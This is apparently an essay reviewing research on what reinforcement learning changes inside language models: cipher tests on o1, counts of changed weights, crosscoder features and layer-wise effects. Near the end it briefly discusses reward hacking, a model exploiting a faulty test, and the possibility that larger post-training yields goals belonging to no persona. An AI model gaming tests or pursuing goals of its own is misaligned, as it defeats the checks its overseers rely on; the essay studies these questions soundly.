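Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" in this sentence, and that the model's imperfect decoding of the letters favours "owl" by 10 to 1. Then "own" is still 100 times more likely overall. With perfect decoding, P(input | output) would be zero for "own", so the likelihood of the sentence would not matter.

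These results concern relative difficulty, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models cannot do the tasks. Asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy considerably. Such errors are not unique to language models, since a person decoding by hand might well misread "owl" too.

### The same test on o1

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On all four tasks in this comparison, o1 and the five older models did better when the answer was likely text. When the answer was unlikely, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens.

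The frequency of the task seemed to matter much less. On the original questions, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, perhaps because both were easy for it. McCoy and colleagues therefore made a harder sorting task in which every word began with the letter i. On this task, o1 was clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

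On the cipher, the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller for o1 (45 points) than for GPT-4 (38 points). One possible reason is that when a model is trained on a verifier's reward with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. A factor of about 6 would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 13% to 47% on unlikely sentences and from 51% to 86% on likely ones. Such training improves accuracy on both kinds of sentence but keeps the gap between them until accuracy gets close to 100%. This comparison is rough, because o1 may not have started from GPT-4 or been trained with such a penalty.

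The results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning replaces everything the model learned from text prediction. They are compatible with the view that the model started as a predictor and was then shaped mainly by rewards, since its training on text prediction could leave the same traces. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show how quickly those traces fade, but neither study did this.

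No one seems to have published a repeat of this design on models newer than o1, and other kinds of test give only indirect evidence. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models generalised poorly when the vocabulary of logic problems was changed. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models did much worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, although many of the counterintuitive problems needed only elementary mathematics. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally more robust. The paper suggests that some right answers depend on recognising familiar wording. But counterintuitive problems are hard for people too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of text probability as the cipher does.

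### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning might have to change much of the network to build a new kind of system inside it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each stage of post-training. It counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Share of weights unchanged |
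|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, several models | 6% to 15% |
| Reinforcement learning and preference training, ten models | 68.5% to 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86% |

The result seems to strongly support the view that the predictor survives almost intact, though 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights is still about 94 billion. Some other weights may also have moved too little to register, because the models store weights in a coarse number format, in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. But the weights that did change seem to be the ones that matter. When the researchers repeated one run with all the other weights frozen, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after full training.

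Mukherjee and colleagues think reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because of the text used for training. It usually trains a model on responses that the model already tends to write, while supervised fine-tuning often uses responses from elsewhere. Fine-tuning on selected samples from a model also changed few weights, and so did direct preference optimisation, although it does not sample from the model during training. KL penalties made little difference. The number of changed weights therefore reflects how familiar the training text was to the model, and it can't be used to tell whether a model imitates or pursues rewards.

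The updates are also hard to interpret. They were almost as complex as they could be, with an average rank above 99% of the maximum. But *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a later finding that a rank-one approximation, the simplest possible, captures most of the gain from RLVR, so most of the complexity may have little effect on behaviour.

### What changes inside the model

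Internal features are closer to behaviour than individual weights are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same base model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, a separate network that reconstructs the internal activity of several models from one shared list of features. If a feature contributes an amount b to the reconstruction of the base model and t to that of the trained one, its score is

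t / (b + t)

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model. After both kinds of training, most features scored close to 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

Performance outside mathematics differed in the same direction. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

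| Model | MATH-500 | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.0 | 78.5 | 20.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 51.8 | 19.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 89.5 | 50.5 |

The jump on CommonsenseQA may overstate what the smaller model learned, because it may only have learned to give its answers in the expected form. The base model scored no better than chance on the five-option questions, whereas Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before reinforcement learning and 76.1 after it.

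To find out what caused the improvement, Shi and colleagues took the questions that only the trained model got right and looked for features that were more active on them after reinforcement learning. They kept only the features that appeared in every task. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them in the base model made it better. So the base model already contained something useful that reinforcement learning strengthened, which fits sharpening better than discovery. But this selection would have excluded any feature that reinforcement learning had created for a single task.

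Such features do seem to exist. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to call tools through reinforcement learning. Steering a single feature found only in the trained model was enough to produce the largest effect on tool use. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, many of them linked to behaviour such as refusing requests. They conclude that post-training teaches something new, but they can't yet tell whether this extends the Assistant persona or is separate from it.

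Most other evidence points towards reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism or acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities. In another study it lists, direct preference optimisation bypassed an ability but left it in place. In a further one, reinforcement learning with fresh samples increased internal activity, while direct preference optimisation had weaker and less consistent effects. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* found a consistent internal effect from supervised fine-tuning but detected none from GRPO. The paper cautions that failing to detect an effect doesn't measure its size.

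### Early and late layers

The guess that an agent forms in the later layers has little support so far. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread fairly evenly over the layers. This gives no sign of a division between earlier and later layers, but it doesn't refute the guess, because equal numbers of changed weights can have very different effects.

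Even a clear change in the later layers would not be evidence of an agent, because supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, also changes those layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that fine-tuning hardly affected the dimensionality of the representations in the lower half of the network but raised it sharply from about 60% of the way up. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found large changes in later layers.

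*Represented but misread* (2026) studied how fine-tuning altered two models' judgements about short chats. In one of them, Apertus, replacing the fine-tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's removed the effect of fine-tuning. Putting the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model was not enough to produce the effect, which took 16 layers. Fine-tuning therefore changes what the early layers do, rather than leaving their simulation unchanged for later layers to use.

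### Predictions without a decisive test

The argument for a mixture depends on the delay between action and reward, but no experiment described here varies that delay. A direct test would train two copies of a base model on the same long tasks, rewarding one after each step and the other only at the end. If the argument is right, the second copy should plan more on new tasks, even when both copies are equally skilled at the training tasks.

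The most important test of the persona account is whether it remains a good guide to behaviour as reinforcement learning grows. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. Their impression is that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurements. Their coin-toss test compares only a base model with a finished one, so it can't show whether fine-tuning, human feedback or verifiable rewards produced the preference.

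A model that exploits a faulty test could be following a rewarded strategy or playing a character who cuts corners, so reward hacking doesn't settle which description is right. The coin toss and the cipher would be more informative if researchers ran them on a series of checkpoints from one long training run. Researchers can already do this with the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, at least for a model with 32 billion parameters.
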